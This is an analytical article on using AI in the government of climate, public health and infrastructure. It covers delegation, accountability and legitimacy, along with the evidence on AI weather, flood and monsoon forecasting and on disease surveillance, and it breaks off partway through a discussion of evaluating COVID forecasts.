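# AI in the government of climate, public health and infrastructure, and how to keep it democratically accountable

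## What is being proposed, and what do accountability and legitimacy mean here?

An AI-driven governance system uses artificial intelligence (AI) to inform, recommend or carry out the decisions of a public authority. Governments already run modest versions, most of which do one job for one department. Climate models forecast which districts will face drought, disease-surveillance algorithms track outbreaks, and city platforms sort transport complaints and send them to the right office.

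The larger proposal is to use AI across all three fields together. A drought affects the water utility, the hospitals and the power company at about the same time, yet each keeps its own records and writes its own plans. Software that could read all those records together might let public authorities see trouble sooner and avoid working against each other. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, makes this case for state and local government in the United States, and a United Nations advisory body on AI has considered what the technology could do for problems that cross borders. The objection is that a system that gathers the facts, predicts the consequences and ranks the choices has done much of the work of governing, though nobody elected it. The argument is therefore mostly about how much of a decision to hand over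 to AI and who answers for it afterwards.

### An older ambition

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Chile's state development corporation, wrote to the British management theorist Stafford Beer for advice. President Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising industries faster than it could manage them. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the plan that resulted, which had four parts: a network of telex machines to carry daily production figures from the factories to a single mainframe computer, software to pick out unusual figures and predict trends, an economic simulator, and a futuristic operations room. Allende told Beer that the system had to be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". By January 1973, according to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator.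 The telex network, the simplest part, proved the most useful. When truck owners tried to shut the country down in October 1972, officials used it to learn which roads were open and where to send fuel. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Critics in the Chilean opposition called the project surveillance, and the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" over a story that Medina judges untrue. Flores came to think that no such system could deal with runaway inflation, hoarding and the threat of violence. The military coup of September 1973 ended both the government and the project.

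In his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, A. Aneesh used "algocracy" for arrangements in which information technology constrains people's part in public decisions. He distinguished it from bureaucracy, which works through legal rules, and from markets, which work through prices. "Government by algorithm" entered the academic literature in 2013. In the same year the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly popularised "algorithmic regulation", by which he meant that laws should fix goals and limits while officials keep revising the detailed rules, much as programmers revise code. The terms overlap, but O'Reilly was recommending a method of management, while "algocracy" is more often used as a warning, especially since the philosopher John Danaher built an argument about legitimacy on it.

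### Five functions

Software can take over one stage of a decision without taking over the next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, sorted the work that a machine can do into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Public policy needs a fifth, because a policy may run for years and somebody has to find out whether it worked. The functions for government are therefore observing, forecasting, comparing options, acting and monitoring results.

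Most of these functions already have an example in Asia. *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a chapter by Aneja, Gupta and John for the United Nations Development Programme, describes a system in Haidian, China, that observes the city through more than 14,000 cameras and 20,000 sensors. The UN's trade and development body forecasts trade volumes from shipping and customs data. Singapore's planners compare options using a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the city that takes in sensor data and lets them simulate a rise in sea level or test a response to a disaster. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a platform acts on its own by assigning residents' complaints to agencies. For monitoring, RAND suggests that software could alert policymakers when a programme fails to reach the people it is for.

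These examples show that the functions exist, but they are much weaker evidence that the functions improve government. Aneja and colleagues call their chapter "partial and speculative" because the region has few cases with evidence over time, and most of those come from rich countries or well-funded Chinese administrations.

Automating a stage also changes the stages around it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work. An official who now reads one summary of forty reports, instead of the reports themselves, has a different job and probably notices different things.

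### How much to hand over

Delegation means handing part of a public decision to a system. It comes in degrees, from supplying a fact to acting without asking anyone:

1. The system supplies facts. A disease-surveillance algorithm tracks an outbreak, and health officials work out what the numbers mean.
2. The system forecasts. A climate model picks out the small areas where drought is likely, and officials decide whether to ration water or send aid.
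3. The system recommends. It ranks several options, and an official picks one or rejects them all.
4. The system prepares an action and waits. One can imagine a program that drafts the order to open a floodgate, which takes effect when an engineer confirms it.
5. The system acts without approval. Pingshan's platform sends a complaint about transport to an agency, sets a deadline, and alerts senior officials if residents keep reporting the same problem.

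Supplying facts, forecasting and recommending all count as decision support, because an official still makes the decision. The scale measures how much the system does, regardless of how much depends on the result. If Pingshan's platform sends a pothole report to the wrong office, somebody waits longer for a repair. A bad drought forecast could steer aid away from the district that needs it, even if a person signs every order.

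*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a shorter scale from earlier work, which classifies systems by whether they suggest a judgement, offload it from the official or supersede the official altogether. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues rightly object that a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of advice, which go wrong in different ways, so the type of software matters too.

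### Four kinds of AI system

A predictive model learns from past cases and returns an estimate for a new one. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The model uses logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded fact by a learned weight and adds up the results, so an auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a glass-box system. Other predictive models, such as deep neural networks, are black boxes. Even experts cannot follow the rule the model has learned and can only test how it behaves. Governments still use them because they often do better on images and other untidy data.

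An optimiser searches for the option with the highest score. First, somebody has to write down what earns points. That formula is the objective function. For a choice among housing sites it might be

$$\text{score}(s) = w_T\,T(s) + w_E\,E(s) + w_H\,H(s)$$

where *T*, *E* and *H* rate site *s* for access to public transport, low emissions and residents' health, and each *w* is the weight given to that goal. Suppose site A rates 9, 6 and 4, and site B rates 5, 6 and 9. With all the weights at 1, B wins by 20 to 19. Double the weight on transport and A wins by 28 to 25. Neither site has changed. The winner depended on a judgement about what matters more, and that judgement is easy to overlook once it has become a number in a program.

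A large language model is an AI model that learns from huge quantities of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft documents. An outside company usually trains it, so the city that uses it has little control over how it works and often cannot see its training data. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models to help business owners with local rules, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Asking a language model for its reasons is only a partial remedy because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, its explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

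An AI agent is usually a language model with access to tools such as databases and other programs. It works through a task in steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that it can query public databases itself. The longer-term plan is for it to coordinate the AI agents of different government agencies. Checking one output at a time is not enough for such a system, so somebody has to watch it while it runs and be able to step in.

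Plenty of government software doesn't learn from data and only applies rules that a programmer wrote, but it can still treat people unfairly. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment. This may exclude women on maternity leave, although the rule never mentions them.

### RAND's housing scenario

RAND gives the fullest description of how these pieces work together. In its example, a county policymaker has a proposal to build low-income housing on the east side and wants to know whether the county needs the units and whether the site is suitable.

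The AI starts by comparing state and local plans and budgets for housing, health and the environment with data on conditions in each community, to find mismatches between what people need and what government provides. It finds that the county does need low-income housing, and also needs transitional housing on the east side, support services such as help with employment, and flood protection.

Next it recommends further sites, which RAND calls "hot spots", that would at once maximise the use of public transport, minimise emissions and promote health. It ranks its recommendations by how well they fit forecasts of climate risk and population growth, and the county's development plans. An optimiser, or something like one, would do this. RAND gives no weights for the goals and doesn't say who would choose the weights.

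The public joins the process after the ranking, when the AI writes one summary for policymakers and another for residents, who read theirs on an online platform and comment. Residents say the estimate of need looks low and leaves out the many domestic workers in the area. The AI then finds that the local economic development plans also miss these workers, and that the school budgets miss their children. It adds sites, recommends moving money between budgets and sends everyone a new summary. The policymaker decides only after this, and RAND stresses how quickly the decision is made.

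This whole scenario is imagined. RAND reports no county that has tried it and no measured results, so the scenario illustrates how the parts would fit together but gives no reason to expect that they would work. RAND sensibly included a mistake in the first estimate, which was corrected by residents who happened to know about the domestic workers and to be on the platform. If they had stayed away, the policymaker would have received a neat ranking based on a bad count, with no sign of the error.

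This is decision support, because a person still makes the formal decision. But the policymaker sees public comments that the AI condensed and a shortlist that the AI drew up, and a site left off the list has little chance of getting built.

### Accountability

If the county builds the housing and it floods, someone should have to answer for that. This is accountability, though people use the word so loosely that it can mean little more than good behaviour.

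Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, gives accountability a narrower meaning that can be checked. Accountability is a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what it did and why. The forum must be able to question those reasons in debate and pass a judgement that may have consequences for the actor. Bovens's example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism. Consequences can be less formal. A minister may face calls to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure.

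Under this definition, neither transparency nor public participation is enough for accountability, though both are often mistaken for it. A county could publish every line of its ranking software without anyone being responsible for examining it. Public participation happens before a decision, and accountability comes after it. The residents in RAND's scenario improve the plan, but they have no power over the policymaker who ignores them, at least until the next election.

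RAND proposes further checks, including an impact assessment before any system goes into use and perhaps an Office of Algorithmic Accountability "to ensure AI systems are responsible for their outputs". That phrase makes the AI systems responsible, but on Bovens's definition the accountable actor must be a person or an organisation. A program can't lose its job or its reputation, so the office would have to pursue the official who relied on the ranking, the agency that bought the software or the company that built it. It would also have to know that the software was in use. RAND counts 150 state bills on government use of AI in 2024, but only 10 legislatures that required a comprehensive inventory of it.

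Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to several existing arrangements and found large differences. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that contain AI as strong. Manufacturers must submit evidence before sale and report failures afterwards, expert committees and Congress can ask questions, and the agency can order a recall. Rost rated COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as strained. Its maker claims trade secrecy over the method, and neither the maker nor the court system has to explain errors before any regular forum. Another analyst might score these arrangements differently, but the comparison suggests that the institutions around a system can matter as much as the software, because COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that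 an auditor could check if the law required it.

### Legitimacy

An official can be fully accountable for a decision she had no right to make. A decision is democratically legitimate when it rightfully binds people, including those who dislike it. This depends on how it was authorised and made, and whether people can still challenge it.

Political scientists who study the European Union divide legitimacy into parts. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is efficient, open to scrutiny and to the groups it affects, and run by people who can be held responsible. She relates the three to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government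 of, by and for the people. Input is government by and of the people, output is government for them, and throughput, which extends Lincoln's phrase, is government *with* them.

Elections to the European Parliament are a source of input legitimacy. The European Central Bank, whose leaders are unelected, relies mainly on output legitimacy, which depends on how well its policies work. The European Commission adds throughput legitimacy when it lets outside groups argue over a law it is still drafting. In RAND's county example, input would come from voters who elected the policymaker, output from housing that stays dry and that families can afford, and throughput from a ranking that tenants could inspect and dispute.

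The case for AI in government rests mostly on the results it promises, such as earlier warnings, fewer clashes between departments and better sites for infrastructure. These results appeal most where the ordinary sources of consent are weak. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argued that European policies mostly avoided legitimacy problems because they were based on broad agreement among governments. He was more worried about newer problems that no member state could handle alone and on which the states were unlikely to agree. Many climate and health problems look like that, so governments will be tempted by a system that promises the best answer without requiring agreement.

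Schmidt argues that a gain in one kind of legitimacy affects the others, for better or worse. A faster ranking might give the county better housing but leave residents less able to see why one neighbourhood got it. If the county published the weights and let people argue about them before running the program, it might get both a better ranking and a fairer process, though it would lose some of the speed.

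## What can AI do for climate forecasting and policy?

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether AI delivers what its supporters in government promise, because anyone can compare a forecast with the actual weather a few days later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has issued daily AI forecasts since 2025, and India's weather service launched an AI forecast of the monsoon in May 2026. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts for days and weeks rather than decades, so it is more relevant to flood warnings and sowing dates than to where to build a sea wall for 2060.

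### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. Weather services have used these models since the 1950s. Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly, so since 1992 the big forecasting centres have run their models many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 10 runs out of 50 produce a storm, forecasters can put the chance of a storm at about 20%.

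A learned model is a neural network that predicts the weather without solving those equations. It is trained on decades of past weather, adjusting its internal weights until it can predict each state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), forecasts up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS runs ten times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025, ECMWF put an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts into daily use alongside the IFS (ECMWF, 2025).

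The AI still depends on the physics-based system. ECMWF trained the current AI ensemble on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, and then on more recent IFS estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Every new forecast also starts from an IFS estimate, which combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS for May 2026, the existing AI ensemble did worse on the new version's data, so ECMWF had to retrain the AI and then replace both systems on the same day.

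ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by taking in the last 30 hours of observations directly, but so far it uses only some of the available observations. For now, a government that closed its physics-based centre to save money would probably lose its AI forecasts too.

Learned models also make strange mistakes, because little in them forces the results to obey physics. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* mentions rain falling without any cloud. An early version of the model kept forecasting rain at the same few spots, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, sometimes 25 millimetres a day under clear skies. ECMWF traced the fault to the importance that training had given to soil moisture, and the false rain disappeared when it cut that importance by a factor of 100. A plausible error that moved around would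 be much harder to spot than this one, which engineers could find because it was absurd and stayed in the same places.

### How good are the forecasts?

ECMWF checks its forecasts against what happened and publishes the results. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI's errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based IFS. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes an earlier test on the weather of 2023, which found a general gain of 12 to 24 hours. This means the AI forecast for five days ahead is about as good as the physics-based forecast for four to four and a half days ahead.

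ECMWF built both systems, so it has less reason than a software vendor to favor one of them. But the AI did less well in an outside test. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, and the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast range they tried. When they applied a statistical correction based on recent errors to both, the gap shrank a good deal, and what remained was mostly in forecasts for the first few days.

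One likely reason is that the AI's grid spacing is about 30 kilometres and the IFS's is about 9, while the wind at a station depends on the nearest hill or coastline. ECMWF's technical advisers had noticed that the AI's advantage on wind was larger over flat country. A national weather service would do well to test both systems at its own stations, with its own corrections applied, before relying on either.

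### Record-breaking weather

Emergency planners care more about record-breaking weather than about ordinary days. heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* reports on a study by a Karlsruhe team led by Zhongwei Zhang. The team found that several AI models did well overall but were worse than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model at forecasting record heat, cold and wind.

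Part of the explanation is that many AI models learn by minimising the squared error, which is the difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C. A forecast of 40 has an average squared error of 50, because it is right half the time and wrong by 10 the other half. A forecast of 35 is always wrong by 5, so its average is 25. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting 35, a temperature that will not occur, and away from forecasting 40, which would be hot enough to fill hospitals.

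Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, repeated the comparison using three AI models and several scoring methods. The AI models missed more records, while the physics model raised more false alarms. When the team scored only the cases where a record was broken, the physics model tended to do better. But that method ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could score well by predicting a record every day. On scores that count both kinds of error, the AI models generally did better. One of those scores isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

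Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the earlier studies compared unlike things. A model trained on squared error estimates the average outcome, whereas a single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome. They instead compared ensembles from both kinds of model, for heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures, depending on the lead time, were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google model. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better than the IFS at predicting whether a record would occur.

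This is good evidence that AI can forecast record heat, but it covers one year and one kind of extreme, and AIFS was not among the models. A standard statistical correction also cut the IFS's share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as the AI's, although the AI still did better on the broader scores. ECMWF's checks show that AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but their strength worse. The mayor of a coastal town may therefore get a better forecast of where a storm will land but a worse one of its winds.

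### Floods

Forecasting a flood requires predicting river flow from rainfall. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) present an ECMWF model that does this with a neural network designed for sequences, so it can account for how wet the previous months were. They trained it first on 40 years of reconstructed weather and river records from 18,588 river basins, then on real IFS forecasts so it would learn to handle forecast errors.

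In tests on 2,003 basins between 2021 and 2024, AIFL had a median score of 0.66 on a standard measure that combines the timing, variability and total volume of river flow, where 1 is perfect. GloFAS, the physics-based global flood system that ECMWF also helps to run, has a reported score of 0.70, but its test was easier because it used reconstructed weather as input. At 1,218 stations covered by both AIFL and Google's flood model, Google's had the higher median, 0.678 to 0.636, though AIFL scored better at 43% of them.

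The median of 0.66 comes from using weather forecasts made one day ahead. It drops to 0.215 with ten-day forecasts, and beyond five days the typical river forecast is worse, on a second measure, than assuming the river will run at its average level. The river model is the same in every case, so the decline comes from the weather forecasts.

Its record on floods is even weaker. Taccari and colleagues defined a flood by how rarely the river gets that high, and they set the thresholds in two ways. In the first, the model's thresholds came from its own simulations of past years. In the second, they used thresholds from measured flows for both the model and the river.

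| Flood expected once in | Detected, model's thresholds | False alerts, model's thresholds | Detected, measured thresholds | False alerts, measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

The test is strict because it counts a flood predicted for the wrong day as a miss. The zeros are probably medians across rivers rather than totals, because some of the 20-year alerts were correct. Still, nobody should rely on this version of AIFL to warn of a rare flood.

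ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) reports, in a summary for the public, "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years". But its table puts false alarms at 15% for the most common floods, even on the model's own thresholds. For the rarest floods, zero false alarms means very little, because a model that almost never predicts such floods has few chances to be wrong. The paper also concludes that the model caught a third of 50-year floods, while its table shows that it caught none.

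The two accounts also differ over how rare the flooding was when Storm Henk hit parts of Belgium in January 2024. The summary calls it roughly a 1-in-20-year flood, but it was a 1-in-5-year flood by the measured thresholds in the paper. AIFL did well there, predicting the flood six days ahead at a station on a small river, although a forecast issued on 27 December missed the peak because the weather forecast behind it had too little rain.

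The researchers published the figures that show the problem, and none of this looks like bad faith. But officials who use the forecasts to plan evacuations or decide when to release water from a reservoir are more likely to read the summary than the table.

### The Indian monsoon

For a farmer who depends on rain, the most useful forecast may be the date the monsoon arrives. Outlook Business reports that the India Meteorological Department has a new forecasting system that combines physics-based models with AI. Every Wednesday, the system issues a forecast up to four weeks ahead for each block, an administrative area smaller than a district. The department plans to send these forecasts to farmers through the agriculture ministry's digital platforms. It also launched a pilot in Uttar Pradesh that forecasts rainfall on a one-kilometre grid.

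The minister who launched the system put its error at around four days. How useful that is depends on how much the monsoon's arrival date varies from year to year. A four-day error would be very useful in a block where the date swings by two weeks, but where the monsoon usually arrives within five days of its average date, a farmer could do nearly as well by assuming the average.

Even an accurate forecast of when the rains will start helps only if the farmer can act on it. A farmer who learns in May that the rain will be late can delay sowing, choose another crop or plant less land, provided that shops have the seed and the moneylender will wait for repayment. Researchers can measure the benefit by giving the forecast to some villages chosen at random, withholding it from others, and comparing what the farmers plant, spend and harvest. Similarly, a satellite alert about a methane leak cuts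 no emissions until somebody repairs the leak, so confirmed repairs are a much better measure of such a service than alerts sent.

### When to act on a forecast

Suppose the forecast gives a 15% chance that a river will flood a town tomorrow. The council can put up barriers and close the low-lying streets, or it can wait. Economists and forecasters have a simple rule for this choice. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the flood came, and *p* the probability of the flood. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs *pL* on average. The council should act when

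$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a council can spend 10 to avoid a flood loss of 50, it should act when the chance of flooding is above 10/50, or 20%. At a 30% chance, waiting would cost 15 on average, so the council should spend the 10, but at 15% waiting would cost only 7.5 and it should hold off.

A weather model can supply *p*, but not *C* or *L*. Suppose the council's loss figure of 50 covers damage to buildings, and tenants point out that it leaves out lost wages and uninsured belongings. Including those raises the loss to 100 and lowers the threshold to 10%, so the same 15% forecast is now a reason to act. If market traders then point out that the closure costs them a day's income, the cost of acting rises from 10 to 20 and the threshold returns to 20%. These are arguments about whose losses count, much like the argument about weights in RAND's housing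 scenario, and a meteorologist has no special authority to settle them. The rule also adds everyone's gains and losses together. It doesn't determine whether the homeowners who stay dry should compensate the traders who lost a day's income, and it cannot account for a possible death until somebody puts a value on one.

A council could debate the costs and losses before the flood season, vote on a threshold and publish it, so that the duty officer could apply it in minutes when a flood threatens. This would avoid much of the delay that public debate usually causes. The council should also revisit the threshold, because acting too readily leads to repeated false alarms, which make people ignore warnings.

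The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Wessel and colleagues found that, three days ahead, record heat occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected IFS ensemble implied. If that error applied evenly, a stated chance of 15% would actually be about 22%, and a city with a 20% threshold would wait when it should have opened its cooling centres. The standard correction forecast too many records, while WeatherNext 2 was almost exactly right on this measure. For a public authority, better calibration may be a stronger reason to use AI than a small gain in average accuracy.

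The costs and losses should also affect the choice of model. In the example with a cost of 10 and a loss of 50, a false alarm wastes 10, while a miss costs 40 more than acting would have, so a miss is four times as bad. But one of the scores on which Biegert and colleagues found AI models ahead can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. A council that bought the model with the best result on that score might get the wrong one for its town.

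### Did a climate policy work?

Governments can also use machine learning to check whether past policies cut emissions. An algorithm can use records from many countries and industries to estimate expected emissions based on economic growth, population, fuel prices and similar factors, then flag sudden drops below that level. Researchers then check which policies began at about the same time. This method covers far more policies than a team could study one by one, and may find successes that nobody was looking for.

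The algorithm finds a drop, but linking it to a policy takes a further inference. Suppose a country's transport emissions were expected to be 100 and came in at 90. If the government raised fuel tax in January and cut rail fares in March, the drop alone cannot show how much each contributed, or whether they worked only in combination. A large haulage firm may also have gone bankrupt in February. Some drops will be due to chance: a search through 1,000 records with a 1% rate of false findings will produce about ten false drops, and if there are enough policies, most of these drops will occur close enough to one to be wrongly attributed to it. A method that looks for sudden breaks will also tend to miss gradual effects, such as those of a building code that saves a little more energy every year.

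Such a search is therefore most useful for identifying which policies deserve a closer look. It cannot prove a minister's claim that her carbon tax worked or, when it finds no break, an opponent's claim that the tax failed.

### Who owns the machinery?

ECMWF owns its supercomputers and trains its own models. It built AIFS from open-source components that others can run. With its May 2026 upgrade, it stopped its real-time runs of AI models developed elsewhere, including Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and its own service continued (ECMWF, 2026). Few towns or regional agencies could stop running outside models and keep their own service going.

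Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, argue that Europe's climate services are exposed to decisions by the owners of the computers and AI models they rely on. Public bodies produce most of the basic data and forecasts, and mostly private firms turn them into flood-risk maps, advice for farmers and plans for cities. The leading firms use cloud computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and many of these services use AI models owned by others. An owner can raise prices, change its terms or withdraw a model, and the public authorities that depend on the service may have no say. Commercial incentives may also favour tools for banks and insurers over tools for poor districts that need to adapt. Larosa and colleagues prefer a publicly governed European AI model run on public computers, with competition among the firms that build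 on it.

They also tried to measure these risks. They listed 72 items, half risks and half opportunities, covering data, models and infrastructure, and the four authors each scored them from 1 to 4. They rated two downstream economic risks as the worst, dependence on proprietary models (3.25) and uncertainty over who is liable for an AI's errors (3).

These scores are weak evidence. All four assessors gave the same score to only 4 items, and on 42 items their highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a four-point scale. Their agreement was 0.25 on a standard measure where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this "moderate", but under the convention it cites, even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667. Averaging the four scores makes them steadier, but the average risk was 2.33 downstream and 2.17 upstream, and a gap that small could easily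 vanish with a different panel. The panel also wasn't a cross-section of opinion, since three of its four members had presented work that year under the title "Climate Services as Public Infrastructure".

The list of risks is more useful than the scores, and there is reason to take dependence seriously even without the scores. Suppose a town refuses permission for a housing estate because a commercial tool's map puts the site at high risk of flooding, and the developer appeals. If the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to reproduce the map or explain it to the court. The town might avoid this by writing access to old versions into the contract before it buys the tool.

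## What can AI do for public health?

Health agencies have worse data than weather services. A thermometer gives a reading at once, but a case of flu reaches the official figures only if the patient sees a doctor and the clinic files a report, which can take a week or two. AI might help agencies notice an outbreak before the official counts show it, forecast how many people will need a hospital bed, and choose whom to test when tests are scarce. The evidence is strongest for forecasting, which was tested live in the United States through the winter of 2025–26.

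### Finding outbreaks in the news

A local newspaper may report a cluster of strange illnesses before any ministry does. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system developed by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects such reports. According to *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities*, an account of the COVID-19 years, it draws on over 13,000 sources in multiple languages. Software sorts the articles by disease, symptom and place, using keywords and, according to *Building the future of public health intelligence*, machine learning. Each health agency sets its own filters, and its staff read the articles that pass them.

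Staff still do most of the judging. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99,945 items reached South Korea's disease control agency through EIOS between June and October 2023. Eight trained people picked out 2,844 possible threats, checked them against other sources and narrowed them to 425.

Eight of those events turned up an average of 20 days before WHO posted them on its sites. The lead was 5 days for bird flu in China and 38 for diphtheria in Guinea. This is encouraging, but WHO may have known about the outbreaks for some time before announcing them. The Korean agency learned of seven other events from WHO's site, and it had not classed another five of WHO's events as threats.

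The results look much worse when detection is timed from the start of the outbreak. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared alerts from EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, with influenza records from 24 countries. The systems caught only 22 of 238 outbreaks within two weeks of onset. In 15 countries, EIOS typically raised the alarm when the outbreak was more than half over. The share of its alerts that were correct ranged from 0% in Costa Rica to 100% in Iran. Seasonal flu is a hard test because it comes every year and newspapers have little reason to report its first week. The systems might do better on an unexpected disease.

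Reading more sources would catch more outbreaks, but it would also take more staff time. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) measured that time at Germany's public health institute during two weeks in July 2023. The duty officer followed 56 sources through EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) while an evaluator followed more than 1,000.

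| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Relevant threats caught, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per threat caught | 76 | about 2,200 |

The longer list found one more threat and was typically half a day faster, but it returned 34,408 extra articles. Four of the 20 threats came only through restricted official channels, which no news filter can replace. The 20 included only threats that the team reported, so an outbreak that everyone missed doesn't count against either list. Of the officer's 56 sources, 21 had stopped supplying articles, and EIOS had not marked 16 of those as inactive.

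An agency can also miss fewer events by using several systems. Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, tested older systems on reports of bird flu from March 2010. Single systems caught between 38% and 72% of events, and all of them together would have caught 93%. But even the most precise system was right in only 24% of its alerts, so an agency using all of them would have had to discard many false alerts.

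Large language models could take over some of this reading. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that weighs written evidence, picks forecasting models and drafts warnings. The evidence that the agent gives early warning comes from one past outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, in which its forecast rose before the official notice. One success chosen afterwards can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

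It is also unclear how much detecting threats earlier changes what governments do. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues asked the six German officers whether threats found through EIOS led to public health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two neither agreed nor disagreed. Some counted telling the ministry as action, while others counted only what the ministry did next.

### How a forecast hub keeps score

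In the United States, dozens of teams from universities, companies and government send weekly forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Each team predicts hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each prediction includes a middle estimate and 11 ranges of different widths.

The hub scores these with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For a single range from *l* to *u*, the score is

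$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where *d* is the distance by which the true number falls outside the range (zero if it falls inside) and *α* is the chance that the team gave to its falling outside. Suppose a team is 80% sure that a state will have between 100 and 200 admissions, so *α* is 0.2. If the true number is 150, the team scores 100, the width of its range. If it is 230, the team pays ten times the miss of 30 as well, and scores 400. A more cautious range of 50 to 250 would have scored 200 in both cases. Teams therefore lose by being vague and lose more by being wrongly confident. The full score is a weighted average over all 11 ranges and the error of the middle estimate.

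The hub also combines the teams' forecasts into an ensemble. A simple way is to take the median of the teams' values for each of the 23 numbers, so that one outlier has little effect. The CDC ensemble has usually been hard to beat, which makes it a good benchmark for an AI system.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers used a program that writes software for this forecasting task. They gave a language model the task, some existing code and ideas from published research. The model rewrote the code, the system scored each new version on recent weeks, and a search procedure chose which versions to develop further. On the 2024–25 season, the resulting forecasts averaged a score of 26 against the ensemble's 29, where lower is better. The system also produced 14 forecasting models that individually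 beat the ensemble.

### The missing Christmas data

That comparison was unfair to the ensemble, because Google ran its test after the season had ended. Suppose hospitals initially report 100 admissions for Christmas week, then report another 50 for the same week in January. Forecasters working in December see only 100 and may conclude that the wave is fading, while a model tested the following May starts from the full 150.

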